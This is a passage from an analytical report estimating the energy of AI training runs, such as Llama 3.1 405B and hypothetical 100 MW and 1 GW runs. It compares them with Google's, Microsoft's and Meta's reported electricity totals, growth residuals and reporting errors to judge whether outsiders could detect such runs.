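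Customers' training runs complicate Meta's electricity total much less than Google's or Microsoft's. Meta classes emissions from assets it leases to others as not relevant, which suggests that nearly all the electricity in its total served its own work. However, Meta agreed in 2025 to rent computing from CoreWeave, and any training it does on servers CoreWeave operates would probably fall outside that total.

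Meta also publishes electricity use for 18 named data center sites, most with several years of figures. Prineville, Oregon, used the most in 2024, at 1.73 TWh, an average of 197 MW. A 1 GW run lasting 90 days needs 2.16 TWh, so none of the named sites could have hosted one that year. Meta's leased facilities together used enough electricity for such a run, but it would have left only 0.91 TWh for everything else in them, less than they used in 2021.

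The smallest standard run uses 0.216 TWh. Only the new sites in Kansas City, Missouri, and Mesa, Arizona, used less than that in 2024, so the site figures rule out only those two. At the other 16 sites, the run would have taken between 12 percent of the year's electricity (in Prineville) and 60 percent (in Gallatin, Tennessee).

Figures from earlier years help an outsider judge whether a site's total is unusual, but they don't explain why it changed. Electricity use in New Albany, Ohio, fell from 0.79 TWh in 2023 to 0.52 TWh in 2024. That drop is larger than the 100 MW run's energy use, and the index gives no reason for it.

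### The energy used to train Llama 3.1 405B

In July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a downloadable language model with 405 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. According to its model card, a short document describing how the model was made, training took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100 chips rated at 700 W. One GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour, so outsiders don't have to guess the number of chips and the length of the run, as they usually do.

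The calculation uses the same server and network factors as the Grok 3 example, with the PUE of 1.08 that Meta reports for its data centers.

| Step | Factor | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 30.84 million GPU-hours at 700 W | | 21.6 GWh |
| Rest of the server | × 1.82 | 39.3 GWh |
| Network and other computing equipment | × 1.14 | 44.8 GWh |
| PUE | × 1.08 | 48.4 GWh |

The last row is close to an upper limit because it assumes all the equipment drew full rated power throughout. With the 70 percent average utilization that EPRI cites, the result falls to 33.9 GWh. That is probably too low, because an average for AI servers includes idle time, while the GPU-hours should mostly cover time when the chips were working. A reasonable central estimate is 40 GWh.

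| Estimate | Run energy | Share of Meta's 2024 total |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone, at rated power | 21.6 GWh | 0.12% |
| With overhead, at 70% utilization | 33.9 GWh | 0.18% |
| Central estimate | 40 GWh | 0.22% |
| With overhead, at full rated power | 48.4 GWh | 0.26% |

The whole run very probably took place in 2024. Meta said in April of that year that its largest model was still training, and EPRI puts the run at about 90 days. If both are right, training began no earlier than mid-January.

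Meta's other figures are consistent with its GPU-hours. It reported using up to 16,000 H100s, which would take 80 days running nonstop to reach 30.84 million GPU-hours. It also put the training computation at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Dividing that by the GPU-hours gives an average speed per chip of about 34 percent of the theoretical maximum, in the middle of EPRI's usual range for large runs.

Llama 3.1 405B's training run used roughly 40 GWh. Averaged over 90 days, that is about 19 MW, or 0.9 percent of Meta's average fleet power in 2024. GPT-4's run drew a similar share of Microsoft's. It used roughly 45 GWh, although Llama 3.1 405B took about 1.8 times as many operations. Newer chips probably account for most of this improvement in efficiency. The smallest standard run uses 216 GWh, about five times as much as either.

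Training Llama 3.1 405B would have used a small share of even a single Meta site's electricity. Meta has not said which site hosted the run. Kansas City and Mesa each used less than 25 GWh in 2024, so neither could have hosted all of it. At any of the other named sites, the run would have used between 2 and 11 percent of the year's electricity.

The 30.84 million GPU-hours cover only the largest of the three Llama 3.1 models. The smaller two, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, together took another 8.5 million. Including them raises the estimate to about 51 GWh, or 0.28 percent of Meta's 2024 electricity.

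Experiments and abandoned models would add far more. If final runs made up about a tenth of Meta's development computing, as Denain and Wu estimate for OpenAI in 2024, the whole program behind Llama 3.1 would have used around 0.5 TWh, or 3 percent of Meta's total electricity use. Meta has not published the figures needed to check the one-tenth share.

### What Meta has disclosed since

Meta also published GPU-hours for Scout and Maverick, two Llama 4 models it released in April 2025. Training both took 7.38 million GPU-hours, less than a quarter of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B. At the same electricity use per GPU-hour, that comes to about 10 GWh, less than 0.1 percent of Meta's total in either 2024 or 2025.

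At the same time, Meta announced a much larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, which it was still training on 32,000 GPUs, so these figures do not mean that its largest runs were shrinking. Meta gave no GPU-hours for Behemoth and did not release the model. If the run lasted 90 days, it would have used about 90 GWh, or 0.4 percent of Meta's 2025 electricity. The duration is an assumption, so this is only a rough indication of the likely scale.

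Meta does not appear to have published GPU-hours for the models it has released since then. Llama 3.1 405B therefore remains the best case for checking the calculation, but it is a poor guide to the size of Meta's runs in 2026.

Meta's data index does not fill the gap, because it gives electricity by site without separating training from other work.

### Prometheus and Hyperion

Meta is building two sites that could support far larger runs: Prometheus in New Albany, Ohio, and Hyperion in Richland Parish, Louisiana. It announced both clusters on July 14, 2025, according to PPC Land's *Meta confronts sustainability tensions amid massive AI infrastructure expansion*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said Prometheus would come online in 2026 with more than 1 GW and Hyperion could grow to 5 GW over several years. The company aimed for Hyperion to reach 2 GW by 2030.

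PPC Land compares the planned electricity use with that of 4 to 5 million American homes. At about 10.5 MWh per home each year, that is 42 to 53 TWh, roughly twice Meta's total use in 2025. Six gigawatts of capacity would have to run at 80 to 100 percent all year to use that much, so the comparison evidently applies to both sites when finished.

Neither site had reached those sizes by late 2026. The three largest AI data centers in Epoch AI's ranking at the end of November belonged to other companies, and the third had 824 MW of IT power. Prometheus and Hyperion were therefore each below 824 MW of IT power, or about 990 MW including cooling and other overhead at a PUE of 1.2. Prometheus could still have been close to its first gigawatt if Meta's figure includes cooling.

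The next table compares the electricity used by a 90-day run that fills each site with Meta's 2025 electricity total, and with that total plus a full year of the site's electricity. The second comparison assumes that the chips do other work when the run ends. Both assume that the announced capacities cover the whole site and that each site averages 70 percent of capacity.

| Site capacity | Run energy | Share of 2025 total | 2025 total plus the site | Share of the larger total |
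|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus, 1 GW | 1.5 TWh | 6.1% | 30.9 TWh | 4.9% |
| Hyperion, 2 GW | 3.0 TWh | 12.2% | 37.1 TWh | 8.2% |
| Hyperion, 5 GW | 7.6 TWh | 30.5% | 55.5 TWh | 13.6% |

The last column is the better guide to the future because any new site a company uses for a run also becomes part of its fleet. At 5 GW, Hyperion alone would use 30.7 TWh a year, more than all of Meta used in 2025. The 90-day run would use less than a quarter of that, and a smaller share of Meta's total with Hyperion included. Growth elsewhere in Meta's fleet would reduce that share further.

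The run itself would also add little to the yearly total if the chips stayed busy the rest of the year. The big increase in Meta's electricity use would come from opening the site. If Hyperion averaged 3.5 GW during a run and 3.2 GW for the rest of the year, the run would use 7.6 TWh but add only about 0.6 TWh to what the site would have used anyway, just over 1 percent of the enlarged total.

Plans for power plants show the expected scale of Meta's electricity demand, though they are a poor measure of actual use. Harder reports that the utility Entergy is pursuing seven gas-fired units in Louisiana, totaling more than 5,200 MW, to serve Meta's data centers. Running at full output all year, they would generate about 46 TWh, nearly twice Meta's 2025 consumption. Meta's data centers would probably use less, because utilities need spare capacity for repairs and peaks in demand. Ohio regulators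 have also approved a 200 MW gas plant specifically for Meta.

Meta's electricity total should include a training run's electricity even if it comes from a gas plant beside the data center. The company reports what percentage of its electricity comes from the grid, more than 99 percent in 2024, which implies that the total also includes electricity from other sources.

A run at Hyperion could be harder to find in the published figures. In October 2025, Meta moved the campus into a joint venture, 80 percent owned by funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital, and agreed to lease it back. Meta's index combines all leased data centers in one line, without locations. If Meta puts Hyperion in that line, the company total would still include the run's electricity, but the site would have no figure of its own.

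## Is a run smaller than a year's growth?

A training run usually uses less electricity than a large cloud company's consumption grows by in a year. A 100 MW run or a gigawatt run lasting 90 days uses less than any of the four hyperscalers added in its latest reported year. A gigawatt run lasting a full year uses more than Microsoft or Meta added, less than Google added and probably less than Amazon added. But comparing a run with total growth doesn't account for how much of that growth outsiders expected, or how little a run adds if its chips would have been busy anyway.

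### Each run as a share of annual growth

The table shows the energy of each standard run divided by the company's annual growth in electricity use. Amazon's growth is a range because outsiders have to infer it.

| Company and year | Annual growth | 100 MW for 90 days | 1 GW for 90 days | 1 GW for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2025 | 11.4 TWh | 2% | 19% | 77% |
| Microsoft, fiscal 2025 | 7.2 TWh | 3% | 30% | 122% |
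| Meta, 2025 | 6.4 TWh | 3% | 34% | 137% |
| Meta, 2024 | 3.1 TWh | 7% | 70% | 283% |
| Amazon, 2025 | 8–16 TWh | 1–3% | 14–27% | 55–110% |

Google's row uses the totals the company first published. With the 37 percent growth that Brandt reports, the increase is 11.8 TWh, and the gigawatt runs use amounts equal to 18 and 74 percent of it.

Meta's two rows show how much the result depends on the year. Its electricity use grew twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, so the same 90-day, one-gigawatt run equals 70 percent of the growth in 2024 and 34 percent in 2025.

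Ordinary growth at a single site can also match a small run. At Stanton Springs, Georgia, Meta used 0.216 TWh more electricity in 2024 than in 2023, the same amount as the 100 MW run. Electricity use grew by more than that at six other named sites, and by 0.88 TWh across the company's leased data centers.

Annual growth is the difference between two years' electricity totals, and both can include training runs. If a company completes a 2.16 TWh run in each of two years, the runs add nothing to its growth between those years. If the energy per run nearly triples each year, as EPRI's figures imply, a run of 0.9 TWh follows one of about 0.3 TWh, and only the extra 0.6 TWh counts as growth. If a run is not repeated, its full energy use is subtracted from the next year's growth. A forecast based on past growth therefore already includes some training, and only an unusually large run would raise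 electricity use noticeably above it.

### The growth residual

Microsoft's electricity use grew by at least 24 percent in each of the five years to fiscal 2025, so an outsider might have expected the 7 TWh increase that year. A run is hard to notice only if it is small compared with the unpredictable part of the growth, called the growth residual.

The simplest way to estimate the residual is to treat average growth as the forecast and measure how far the yearly rates typically fall from it. Microsoft's rates were 26.5, 33.3, 29.8, 26.6 and 24.1 percent. Their average is 28.1 percent, and their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 3.6 percentage points. Multiplying that by the fiscal 2024 total gives the typical residual in terawatt-hours:

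0.036 × 29.8 TWh = 1.1 TWh

The 100 MW run is about a fifth of this residual, and the 90-day gigawatt run is about twice the residual. The next table applies the same method to Meta and Google, using their growth rates from 2021 to 2025 and their 2024 totals.

| Company | Spread of growth rates | Typical residual | 100 MW for 90 days | 1 GW for 90 days | 1 GW for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
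| Microsoft | 3.6 points | 1.1 TWh | 0.2 × residual | 2.0 × residual | 8.3 × residual |
| Meta | 6.6 points | 1.2 TWh | 0.2 × residual | 1.8 × residual | 7.2 × residual |
| Google | 7.7 points | 2.5 TWh | 0.1 × residual | 0.9 × residual | 3.5 × residual |

Amazon has no row because it does not publish a series of totals. The range for its 2025 growth alone spans 8 TWh, more than three times Google's residual.

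Suppose a verifier raises an alarm whenever Microsoft's total exceeds the forecast by more than two residuals, or 2.1 TWh. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, there will be a false alarm in about 2 percent of years. A run that added 2.16 TWh would set off the alarm about half the time. A run that added 0.216 TWh would set it off about 4 percent of the time, only slightly more often than if there were no run. The year-long gigawatt run would almost always set it off if all of its 8.76 TWh were additional.

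### How little five growth rates can support

These residuals are rough estimates. Under standard statistical assumptions, the 95 percent confidence interval for Microsoft's spread runs from 2.1 to 10.2 points, or 0.6 to 3.0 TWh. The 90-day gigawatt run could be more than three times the true residual or only 70 percent of it. The data also can't establish that Meta's growth is less predictable than Microsoft's, even though Meta's measured spread is nearly twice as wide.

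The residual also depends on the forecasting rule. Microsoft's yearly increases were 2.9, 4.5, 5.4, 6.3 and 7.2 TWh, and each of the last three was about 0.9 TWh larger than the one before. An outsider who expected the increase to grow by the same amount as it had the year before would have missed the fiscal 2024 and 2025 totals by less than 0.1 TWh. Compared with errors that small, even the 100 MW run would stand out. But the same rule would have missed the fiscal 2023 total by 0.8 TWh, and a rule that fits a few numbers is easy to find after seeing them.

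The rules also give different forecasts. For fiscal 2026, assuming average growth gives 47.4 TWh for Microsoft, while assuming another step of 0.9 TWh gives about 45.2 TWh. The gap between these two reasonable forecasts is slightly larger than the energy used by the 90-day gigawatt run.

Meta's growth rates also seem to follow a pattern, alternating between fast and slow years (31, 22, 33, 20 and 35 percent). This is weak evidence that 2026 will be slow, because five different numbers in random order alternate like this about 27 percent of the time.

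Google's electricity use in 2025 was well above what its past growth suggested. A forecast that repeated 2024's growth of 27 percent would have given 40.9 TWh, which is 2.7 TWh too low. One based on average growth between 2021 and 2024 would have been 4.7 TWh too low. A longer record would not have helped. TechRadar's *Google's data centers using more power than ever before* puts the company's data center use at about 4 TWh in 2014, which implies average growth of 23 percent a year over the following decade. At that rate, the 2025 forecast for Google's data centers would have been 4.6 TWh too low.

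In every case, the unexpected growth exceeds the energy of a 90-day gigawatt run, but a Gemini run of that size in 2025 looks unlikely. Anyone who took the growth as a sign of such a run would probably have been wrong.

### Better forecasts

Knowing Microsoft's revenue does not help an outsider shrink the residual much, although companies publish revenue every quarter, long before their electricity data. Across all five years, the growth rates of Microsoft's revenue and electricity use are almost uncorrelated. In fiscal 2023, for example, revenue grew only 7 percent, the slowest rate of the five years, while electricity use grew 30 percent. The electricity Microsoft used per million dollars of revenue rose from 75 MWh in fiscal 2020 to 131 MWh in fiscal 2025, so even a perfect revenue forecast would leave the electricity total uncertain.

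Most industry forecasts cover more than one year. S&P Global expects Google's data center capacity to grow more than 55 percent by 2030. At the 2025 growth rate, the data centers' electricity use would rise 55 percent in about 16 months. Because the forecast is a minimum for several years of expansion, it is of little use for estimating the next annual total.

National forecasts vary widely as well. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* compares the main US estimates, including one from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which estimated that US data centers used 176 TWh in 2023. The laboratory projected 325 to 580 TWh for 2028, which implies growth of 13 to 27 percent a year. For a company using 40 TWh a year, the difference between those rates is more than 5 TWh in a single year. Mytton is skeptical of the highest scenarios because companies have strong incentives to improve efficiency,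 but discounting them would only narrow the range.

Information about individual sites is more promising. An outsider who knew that Microsoft's two Fairwater sites would add about 2.4 TWh in fiscal 2026 could include that in the forecast, but could count it twice, since past growth also came largely from new sites. Announcements alone are a poor basis for the adjustment. Mytton describes an announced data center as a claim on power, land and equipment, which may turn into electricity use late or never.

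### When a run adds almost nothing

All the comparisons so far assume that a run's full energy is additional. That is often wrong. A company with a fixed number of chips and plenty of work for them has to stop or postpone something to make room for a large run. The run's effect on the total is then only its added load:

added load = (run power − power the chips would otherwise have drawn) × hours

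For the 90-day gigawatt run, the result can be anything from zero to the full 2.16 TWh.

| What the chips would otherwise have done | Power without the run | Added load | Compared with Microsoft's residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other work at the same power | 1 GW | 0 | 0 |
| Other work at slightly lower power | 0.8 GW | 0.43 TWh | 0.4 × residual |
| Other work about half the time | 0.5 GW | 1.08 TWh | 1.0 × residual |
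| Nothing, because they would have been off | 0 | 2.16 TWh | 2.0 × residual |

A training run adds almost no load when it uses existing chips that are already busy. If other work kept those chips busier than training does, the run would lower the company's total electricity use.

The added load is large if the company would otherwise have left the chips idle or not installed them. Idle chips still draw some power if they are switched on, so using them adds less than the run's full energy. A site built only for the run adds more than the run's energy if it stays in use afterward, because all the electricity it ever uses results from the decision to do the run.

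Real sites are rarely built for just one training run. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in New Carlisle comes close, because Amazon built it for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that it held about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, with more than 600 MW of IT power. But Anthropic would presumably want those chips even if an agreement ruled out its largest run.

A large training run at Anthropic would probably displace other research more than customer service, since most of the company's computing expenses in 2025 went to research and training, according to Epoch AI. Microsoft uses its own servers to offer OpenAI's models to customers, and OpenAI may have no power to reassign those servers to training. Epoch AI estimates that this service could require up to a quarter as much computing as OpenAI's own fleet.

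Displaced work can also move to another company. If OpenAI trains a model on Microsoft's chips and shifts its ChatGPT traffic to Oracle's, Microsoft's total electricity use may hardly change while Oracle's rises. Postponing experiments can move the extra electricity use into the next reporting year. In both cases the run increases electricity use, but someone looking at only one company for one year would miss it.

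### How busy the chips are

Evidence on utilization suggests that displacement is common but incomplete. Demand for AI chips is strong. Mytton quotes Amazon's earnings report for the first quarter of 2026, which described Trainium2 as largely sold out and the newer Trainium3 as nearly fully subscribed. But customers can leave some of the chips they rent idle. Those with long contracts pay whether or not they use the chips, so they have good reason to fill the gaps between runs. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing on such contracts.

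Power data are more direct but very general. EPRI's 70 percent average for AI servers and Epoch AI's range of 60 to 80 percent for large sites are low enough that a run could raise consumption. Mytton describes a large training run as many GPUs working at high utilization in one place, and AI agents as producing smaller, more variable jobs that also rely heavily on ordinary processors. If that is right, the same AI chips should draw more power in training than in serving agents. However, Mytton gives no measurements of the difference, and training also has phases of low activity.

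A calculation can at least bound the likely effect. Suppose a run draws 90 percent of the equipment's rated power and the work it displaces would have drawn 70 percent. Then 22 percent of the run's energy is on top of what the company would have used anyway. In a more extreme case, where training draws 100 percent and the other work would have drawn 60 percent, that share is 40 percent.

| Standard run | Run energy | Added load at 22% | Added load at 40% |
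|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW for 90 days | 0.216 TWh | 0.05 TWh | 0.09 TWh |
| 1 GW for 90 days | 2.16 TWh | 0.48 TWh | 0.86 TWh |
| 1 GW for a year | 8.76 TWh | 1.9 TWh | 3.5 TWh |

On these assumptions, neither 90-day run exceeds the typical residual at Microsoft, Meta or Google. The 90-day gigawatt run would set off the two-residual alarm at Microsoft 6 to 12 percent of the time, compared with about half the time if all its energy were additional. The chance of detecting the year-long run falls from near certainty to between 44 and 90 percent.

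The percentages for training and other work are assumptions, and measurements from one company could change them considerably. If the displaced work would have drawn half as much power as training, the 90-day gigawatt run would add about one Microsoft residual. It would add two only if the chips would otherwise have been almost completely off.

### Why new capacity reveals chips and not a run

Displacement can hide a very large run in a company's electricity use, but the run needs many chips, and newly installed chips raise that use once they are working. Growth in electricity use is therefore useful evidence about capacity. An unexpected rise of 7 TWh would be a good reason to look for a large new site.

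Readers could still learn very little from the rise about what the site did. Suppose a hyperscaler opens a site on January 1, trains one model at 1 GW for 90 days, and then serves users at 0.8 GW for the rest of the year. The site uses 7.4 TWh. If it serves users from the start and never hosts the run, it uses 7.0 TWh. If the site hosted the run but opened about three weeks later, the 0.4 TWh difference would disappear.

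An outsider would therefore need to know the site's opening date to within days or weeks, and its capacity and utilization to within a few percent, to recognize the run. Public estimates are much less precise. Epoch AI's usual margin of error is a factor of 1.4 either way, which for a site expected to use 7 TWh a year gives a range of 5 to 9.8 TWh. That range is many times wider than the effect of the run.

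Growth in a company's electricity use can set a rough limit on runs that depend entirely on new chips. Meta's use rose by 3.1 TWh in 2024, an average of 0.35 GW, so a year-long gigawatt run that year would have had to take most of its power from other work. The limit is weaker for short runs, because a site that operates for only part of the year adds little to the annual average. It is also weaker when a company shuts down old servers while installing new ones, because the new servers then use more electricity than the net increase.

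The 1.2 GW of capacity that Amazon added in the fourth quarter of 2025 contributed little to its electricity use that year, but by January it could have supported a training run averaging more than 0.8 GW at 70 percent utilization. Nearly all of the resulting growth in electricity use in 2026 would occur whether Amazon's customers used the chips for one large run or for thousands of smaller jobs.

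## How accurate the reported totals are

The electricity totals that Google, Microsoft and Meta publish are probably accurate to within 1 or 2 percent. For a company that uses 40 TWh a year, that is an error of 0.4 to 0.8 TWh, which is more than the 100 MW run uses but much less than either gigawatt run uses. The companies publish no error margins, so this estimate is based on how they fill gaps in their data, how much they later revise their totals, what outside reviewers check and how accurate electricity meters are. Amazon publishes no total, and outsiders' estimates of it are far less certain than the company's own records are likely to be.

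### How companies fill gaps in their data

All four companies start with measured data, such as meter readings and utility bills, and estimate whatever is missing. Ernst & Young describes Google's rules in its review of Alphabet's data, and Meta describes its own in its data index. Microsoft's rules are in its *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report Data Fact Sheet* (2026), and most of Amazon's are in its *Renewable Energy Methodology* (2025).

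| Company | How it estimates missing electricity data |
|---|---|
| Google | Floor area, multiplied by typical use for that type of building |
| Microsoft | Capacity in megawatts or floor area, multiplied by a coefficient |
| Amazon | Spending on electricity, or use at similar buildings scaled by floor area or business activity |
| Meta | Data from its other operations, or published figures for energy use per square foot |

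When Amazon cannot obtain a data center's actual consumption, it uses data from similar operations and adjusts for differences in equipment efficiency. Ernst & Young included this rule in its May 2026 review.

An estimate of electricity use based on spending would include a training run, because the run raises the electricity bill, but a rise in electricity prices would also increase the estimate. Estimates based on a building's floor area or capacity would leave the run out, because it changes neither.

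Suppose Microsoft leases a building with a capacity of 125 MW, has no meter data for it and assumes that it draws 60 percent of capacity on average. Microsoft would estimate the building's annual consumption as 75 MW for 8,760 hours, or 0.657 TWh. If the building actually draws 100 MW during a 90-day training run and 75 MW for the rest of the year, it consumes 0.711 TWh. The company's total would be too low by 0.054 TWh, which is all of the extra electricity the building used during the run.

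The reported total can also be too high. If a company calculates its coefficient from sites with meters, a training run at one of those sites raises the coefficient and therefore the estimates for buildings without meters. If meters cover nine-tenths of the company's capacity, a run that adds 0.9 TWh at the metered sites would add another 0.1 TWh to the estimates for the rest.

### How much of a total might be estimates

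None of the four companies publishes what fraction of its electricity total is estimated. For Google, the fraction is probably small. Its typical-use figures vary "by office type", which suggests that it applies them mainly to offices. Offices and other facilities outside its data centers used 1.17 TWh in 2025. Even if Google estimated all of that and was wrong by 20 percent, the error would be 0.23 TWh, about as much electricity as the 100 MW run uses.

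Google also seems to have good data for its servers in other firms' buildings. Ernst & Young reports that Alphabet has actual figures for the electricity its computing equipment uses at these sites. Alphabet has less complete data on the buildings' cooling and other overhead, and uses an industry-average PUE for sites where it has none. Google's electricity total excludes that overhead, so these gaps don't affect it.

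Microsoft's fraction is harder to judge because its leased data centers probably use close to 20 TWh a year. The table shows how far off Microsoft's reported total would be if the company estimated part of that electricity and all the estimates were wrong in the same direction.

| Part of leased electricity that Microsoft estimates | Error if estimates are 10% off | Error if estimates are 20% off |
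|---|---|---|
| 10% (2 TWh) | 0.2 TWh | 0.4 TWh |
| 25% (5 TWh) | 0.5 TWh | 1.0 TWh |
| 100% (20 TWh) | 2.0 TWh | 4.0 TWh |

For the error to be as large as the electricity used by the 90-day gigawatt run, Microsoft would have to estimate more than half of its leased electricity and be wrong by 20 percent. That seems unlikely, since a landlord that supplies tens of megawatts to a tenant will normally meter and bill for the power. The errors would partly cancel if Microsoft's estimates were too high at some sites and too low at others, but not if a single wrong coefficient shifted them all in the same direction.

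### Restatements

Companies sometimes correct a past year's figure in a later report, and the size of the correction gives some idea of how wrong the first figure was. Microsoft's *2025 Environmental Sustainability Report Data Fact Sheet* (2025) and the 2026 edition give the same electricity totals, to the megawatt-hour, for every fiscal year from 2020 to 2024.

Between the same two editions, Microsoft made large corrections to its water consumption figures, lowering the one for fiscal 2023 by 26 percent and raising the one for fiscal 2024 by 15 percent. Microsoft says it found previously unreported volumes and applied its newer estimation method to earlier years. Most of its sites have no meters for the water they discharge, so its water figures depend much more on estimates than its electricity figures do.

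The original electricity totals may be inexact even though Microsoft hasn't changed them. Microsoft recalculates past figures only when the changes are "significant", and its fact sheet doesn't define "significant" as a percentage. An error of 0.2 TWh in fiscal 2024 would have been 0.7 percent of the total, and Microsoft might reasonably not have corrected it.

Google probably reduced its 2024 total, but the exact amount is uncertain because the 37 percent growth that Axios reports for 2025 is rounded. The true rate could be from 36.5 to 37.5 percent, which gives the range in the first row of the table below. For data centers, the table uses the 38.4 percent growth reported by S&P Global.

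| Google in 2024 | First published | Implied by 2025 growth | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole company | 32.18 TWh | 31.70–31.93 TWh | −0.25 to −0.48 TWh |
| Data centers | 30.83 TWh | about 30.65 TWh | about −0.2 TWh |

New Project Media's figure of an 11.8 TWh increase for data centers also implies a reduction of about 0.2 TWh. The rest of the change, roughly 0.05 to 0.3 TWh, would have to come from offices and other facilities, which originally accounted for only 1.35 TWh. A correction there would make sense because floor-area estimates are probably most common in offices. But growth rates alone aren't enough to identify the cause, and Google could also have changed which facilities it counts.

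Calculating an earlier total from a growth rate can suggest a restatement that never happened. TechRadar reports that Google's electricity use grew 17 percent in 2023. Applying that rate to the company total would imply a 2022 figure about 0.15 TWh below the published one. But 17 percent is the rounded growth rate for Google's data centers, and the whole company grew 16 percent. This mistake is less likely with the 2025 rates because the company and data center figures both suggest a downward restatement.

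If the revision is real, Google's first total for 2024 was 0.8 to 1.5 percent higher than its own corrected figure. The difference is at most about a fifth of the 90-day gigawatt run's energy.

### What outside reviewers check

Deloitte & Touche reviewed Microsoft's fiscal 2025 figures, including the electricity total, and its letter of July 2026 appears in Microsoft's fact sheet. The review gives limited assurance, which means Deloitte looked for signs that the figures needed a material correction and found none. Deloitte did not give an opinion that the figures were right, which would have required an examination. An examination involves much more testing and gives what accountants call reasonable assurance.

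Deloitte asked questions and looked for figures that seemed out of line. For a selection of the data, it also checked the arithmetic, compared figures with underlying records or watched how Microsoft collected them. A review like this could well catch a misplaced decimal point or a missing region, but it is less likely to catch a coefficient that is 10 percent too low for a group of leased buildings.

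The letter includes a warning that different but acceptable methods "may have resulted in materially different amounts". This warning covers all the reviewed information, including greenhouse gas emissions, where the choice of method matters far more than it does for electricity. For example, Microsoft's emissions from purchased energy in fiscal 2025 were 12.0 million tons by the location-based method and 2.7 million by the market-based one. Electricity has no comparable pair of methods, and the main choices are which buildings to count and how to fill gaps in the data. Ernst & Young uses very similar wording for both Alphabet and Amazon, so the warning is probably standard language and not a finding about any one company.

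The limits on what Deloitte reviewed matter more for detecting a run. Deloitte did not review the list of electricity use by location, which is much better than the company total for ruling out large runs at particular sites. In this letter, Deloitte also gave no assurance on earlier years, although Microsoft obtained a separate limited review of each year's figures when it first published them.

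An error is material if it is large enough to affect the decisions of someone relying on the figures. Neither Deloitte's letter nor Ernst & Young's letters for Alphabet and Amazon give a numerical threshold. The next table uses 5 percent purely as an illustration.

| Company | 5% of latest total | 100 MW for 90 days (0.216 TWh) | 1 GW for 90 days (2.16 TWh) | 1 GW for a year (8.76 TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
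| Google | 2.18 TWh | Below | Just below | Above |
| Microsoft | 1.85 TWh | Below | Above | Above |
| Meta | 1.24 TWh | Below | Above | Above |

Under that threshold, a reviewer could find that Google had left out all the electricity for a 90-day gigawatt run and still not require a correction. But the threshold is only the largest error a reviewer would tolerate, and the actual error could be far smaller.

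### Changes in what counts

A total that is accurate under a company's rules can still mislead someone who compares it with another year or another company. The clearest case is Meta, which began counting the overhead in leased data centers as its own in 2023 but did not revise earlier years. Its reported electricity use in those buildings nearly doubled that year, from 1.11 to 2.19 TWh.

Meta describes the new treatment as a change to its emissions accounts, but the electricity figures probably changed too. If Meta had added overhead only to the emissions, emissions per megawatt-hour at the leased sites would have jumped, but they rose only 6 percent. With a PUE between 1.2 and 1.54, overhead would account for 0.36 to 0.77 TWh of the 2023 figure. Without that overhead, Meta's total would have grown 27 to 30 percent that year instead of 33 percent. An outsider could have mistaken the accounting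 change for the electricity used by two or three 100 MW training runs.

The same change would raise Google's reported total by more, because that total leaves out perhaps 1.2 TWh of overhead. The increase would equal more than half the energy of the 90-day gigawatt run, even if Google installed no new servers.

One document can contain two electricity figures for the same company and year. Ernst & Young reports that Alphabet purchased 43.48 TWh of electricity in 2025 and consumed 43.59 TWh in total. The 0.11 TWh difference was generated on site and equals half the energy of the 100 MW run, so comparing one year's purchased electricity with another year's total would cause a noticeable error.

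Acquisitions can also add electricity. Microsoft begins to include a company it buys in the year after the purchase closes. It completed its purchase of the game company Activision Blizzard King in October 2023, in fiscal 2024, so Activision's electricity would first count in fiscal 2025 and add to that year's growth. Microsoft does not give the amount. To match the energy of the 100 MW run, Activision would have to draw about 25 MW on average all year.

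Meta's reported total also depends on when a new building passes from construction to operation, because Meta treats electricity used for construction as outside its operational control and does not count it as its own purchased energy. If a building draws 100 MW, moving that date by a month changes the year's total by about 0.07 TWh.

Comparisons between companies are less exact because their reporting years differ. Microsoft's fiscal 2025 ended six months before Google's 2025 reporting year. If Microsoft's electricity use kept growing 24 percent a year, it would have used about 41.2 TWh in calendar 2025, compared with the 37.0 TWh it reported for fiscal 2025. That gap is nearly twice the energy of the 90-day gigawatt run. Adding or comparing the two companies' totals without adjusting for the different dates would therefore introduce an error, even if both totals are correct.

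### The case for trusting the meters

The totals may be more reliable than the formal warnings and estimation rules suggest. Most of the electricity goes to large sites, where both the supplier and the customer have good reason to want an accurate bill. For example, Microsoft's Boydton data centers used 3.11 TWh in fiscal 2025. At an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour, a 1 percent billing error there would come to almost $1.9 million a year.

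Meters that utilities use to bill customers of this size typically have a rated accuracy of 0.5 percent or better. If each location on Microsoft's list had an independent error of 0.5 percent, the errors would partly cancel, and the combined error for 15.9 TWh would be about 0.025 TWh, or roughly a ninth of the 100 MW run's energy. If every meter in the company were wrong by 0.5 percent in the same direction, the error would be 0.19 TWh, still slightly less than that run uses.

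Errors that stay the same from year to year matter even less for measuring growth. If all of Microsoft's meters read 0.5 percent too high in both fiscal 2024 and 2025, each total would be too high by 0.15 to 0.19 TWh, but the increase between them would be overstated by less than 0.04 TWh.

Rounding causes little error in the original documents. Alphabet rounds its electricity figures to the nearest 100 MWh, so rounding changes each figure by at most 50 MWh, compared with the 216,000 MWh used by the 100 MW run. Late bills shouldn't matter much either, since Google publishes its totals about six months after the year ends and Microsoft waits more than a year.

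A company's reported total can be too low even if its meters are accurate, because the company may leave a meter out. Microsoft's discovery of unreported water volumes shows that a large company can overlook data for years. The same could happen with electricity, although a company would be more likely to notice a missing bill for a large data center. It could more easily overlook a site that averaged 25 MW, which would use as much electricity in a year as the 100 MW run.

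### Which runs fall inside the error

The main unknown is how much of their electricity the companies estimate rather than meter, so the table gives three cases. The first assumes that meters cover nearly all of it and that most of the meters' errors cancel. The other two assume that all meters are off by 0.5 percent and add an error from estimates, treating the two errors as independent.

| Assumption | Error | Google | Microsoft | Meta |
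|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no estimates | 0.2% | 0.09 TWh | 0.07 TWh | 0.05 TWh |
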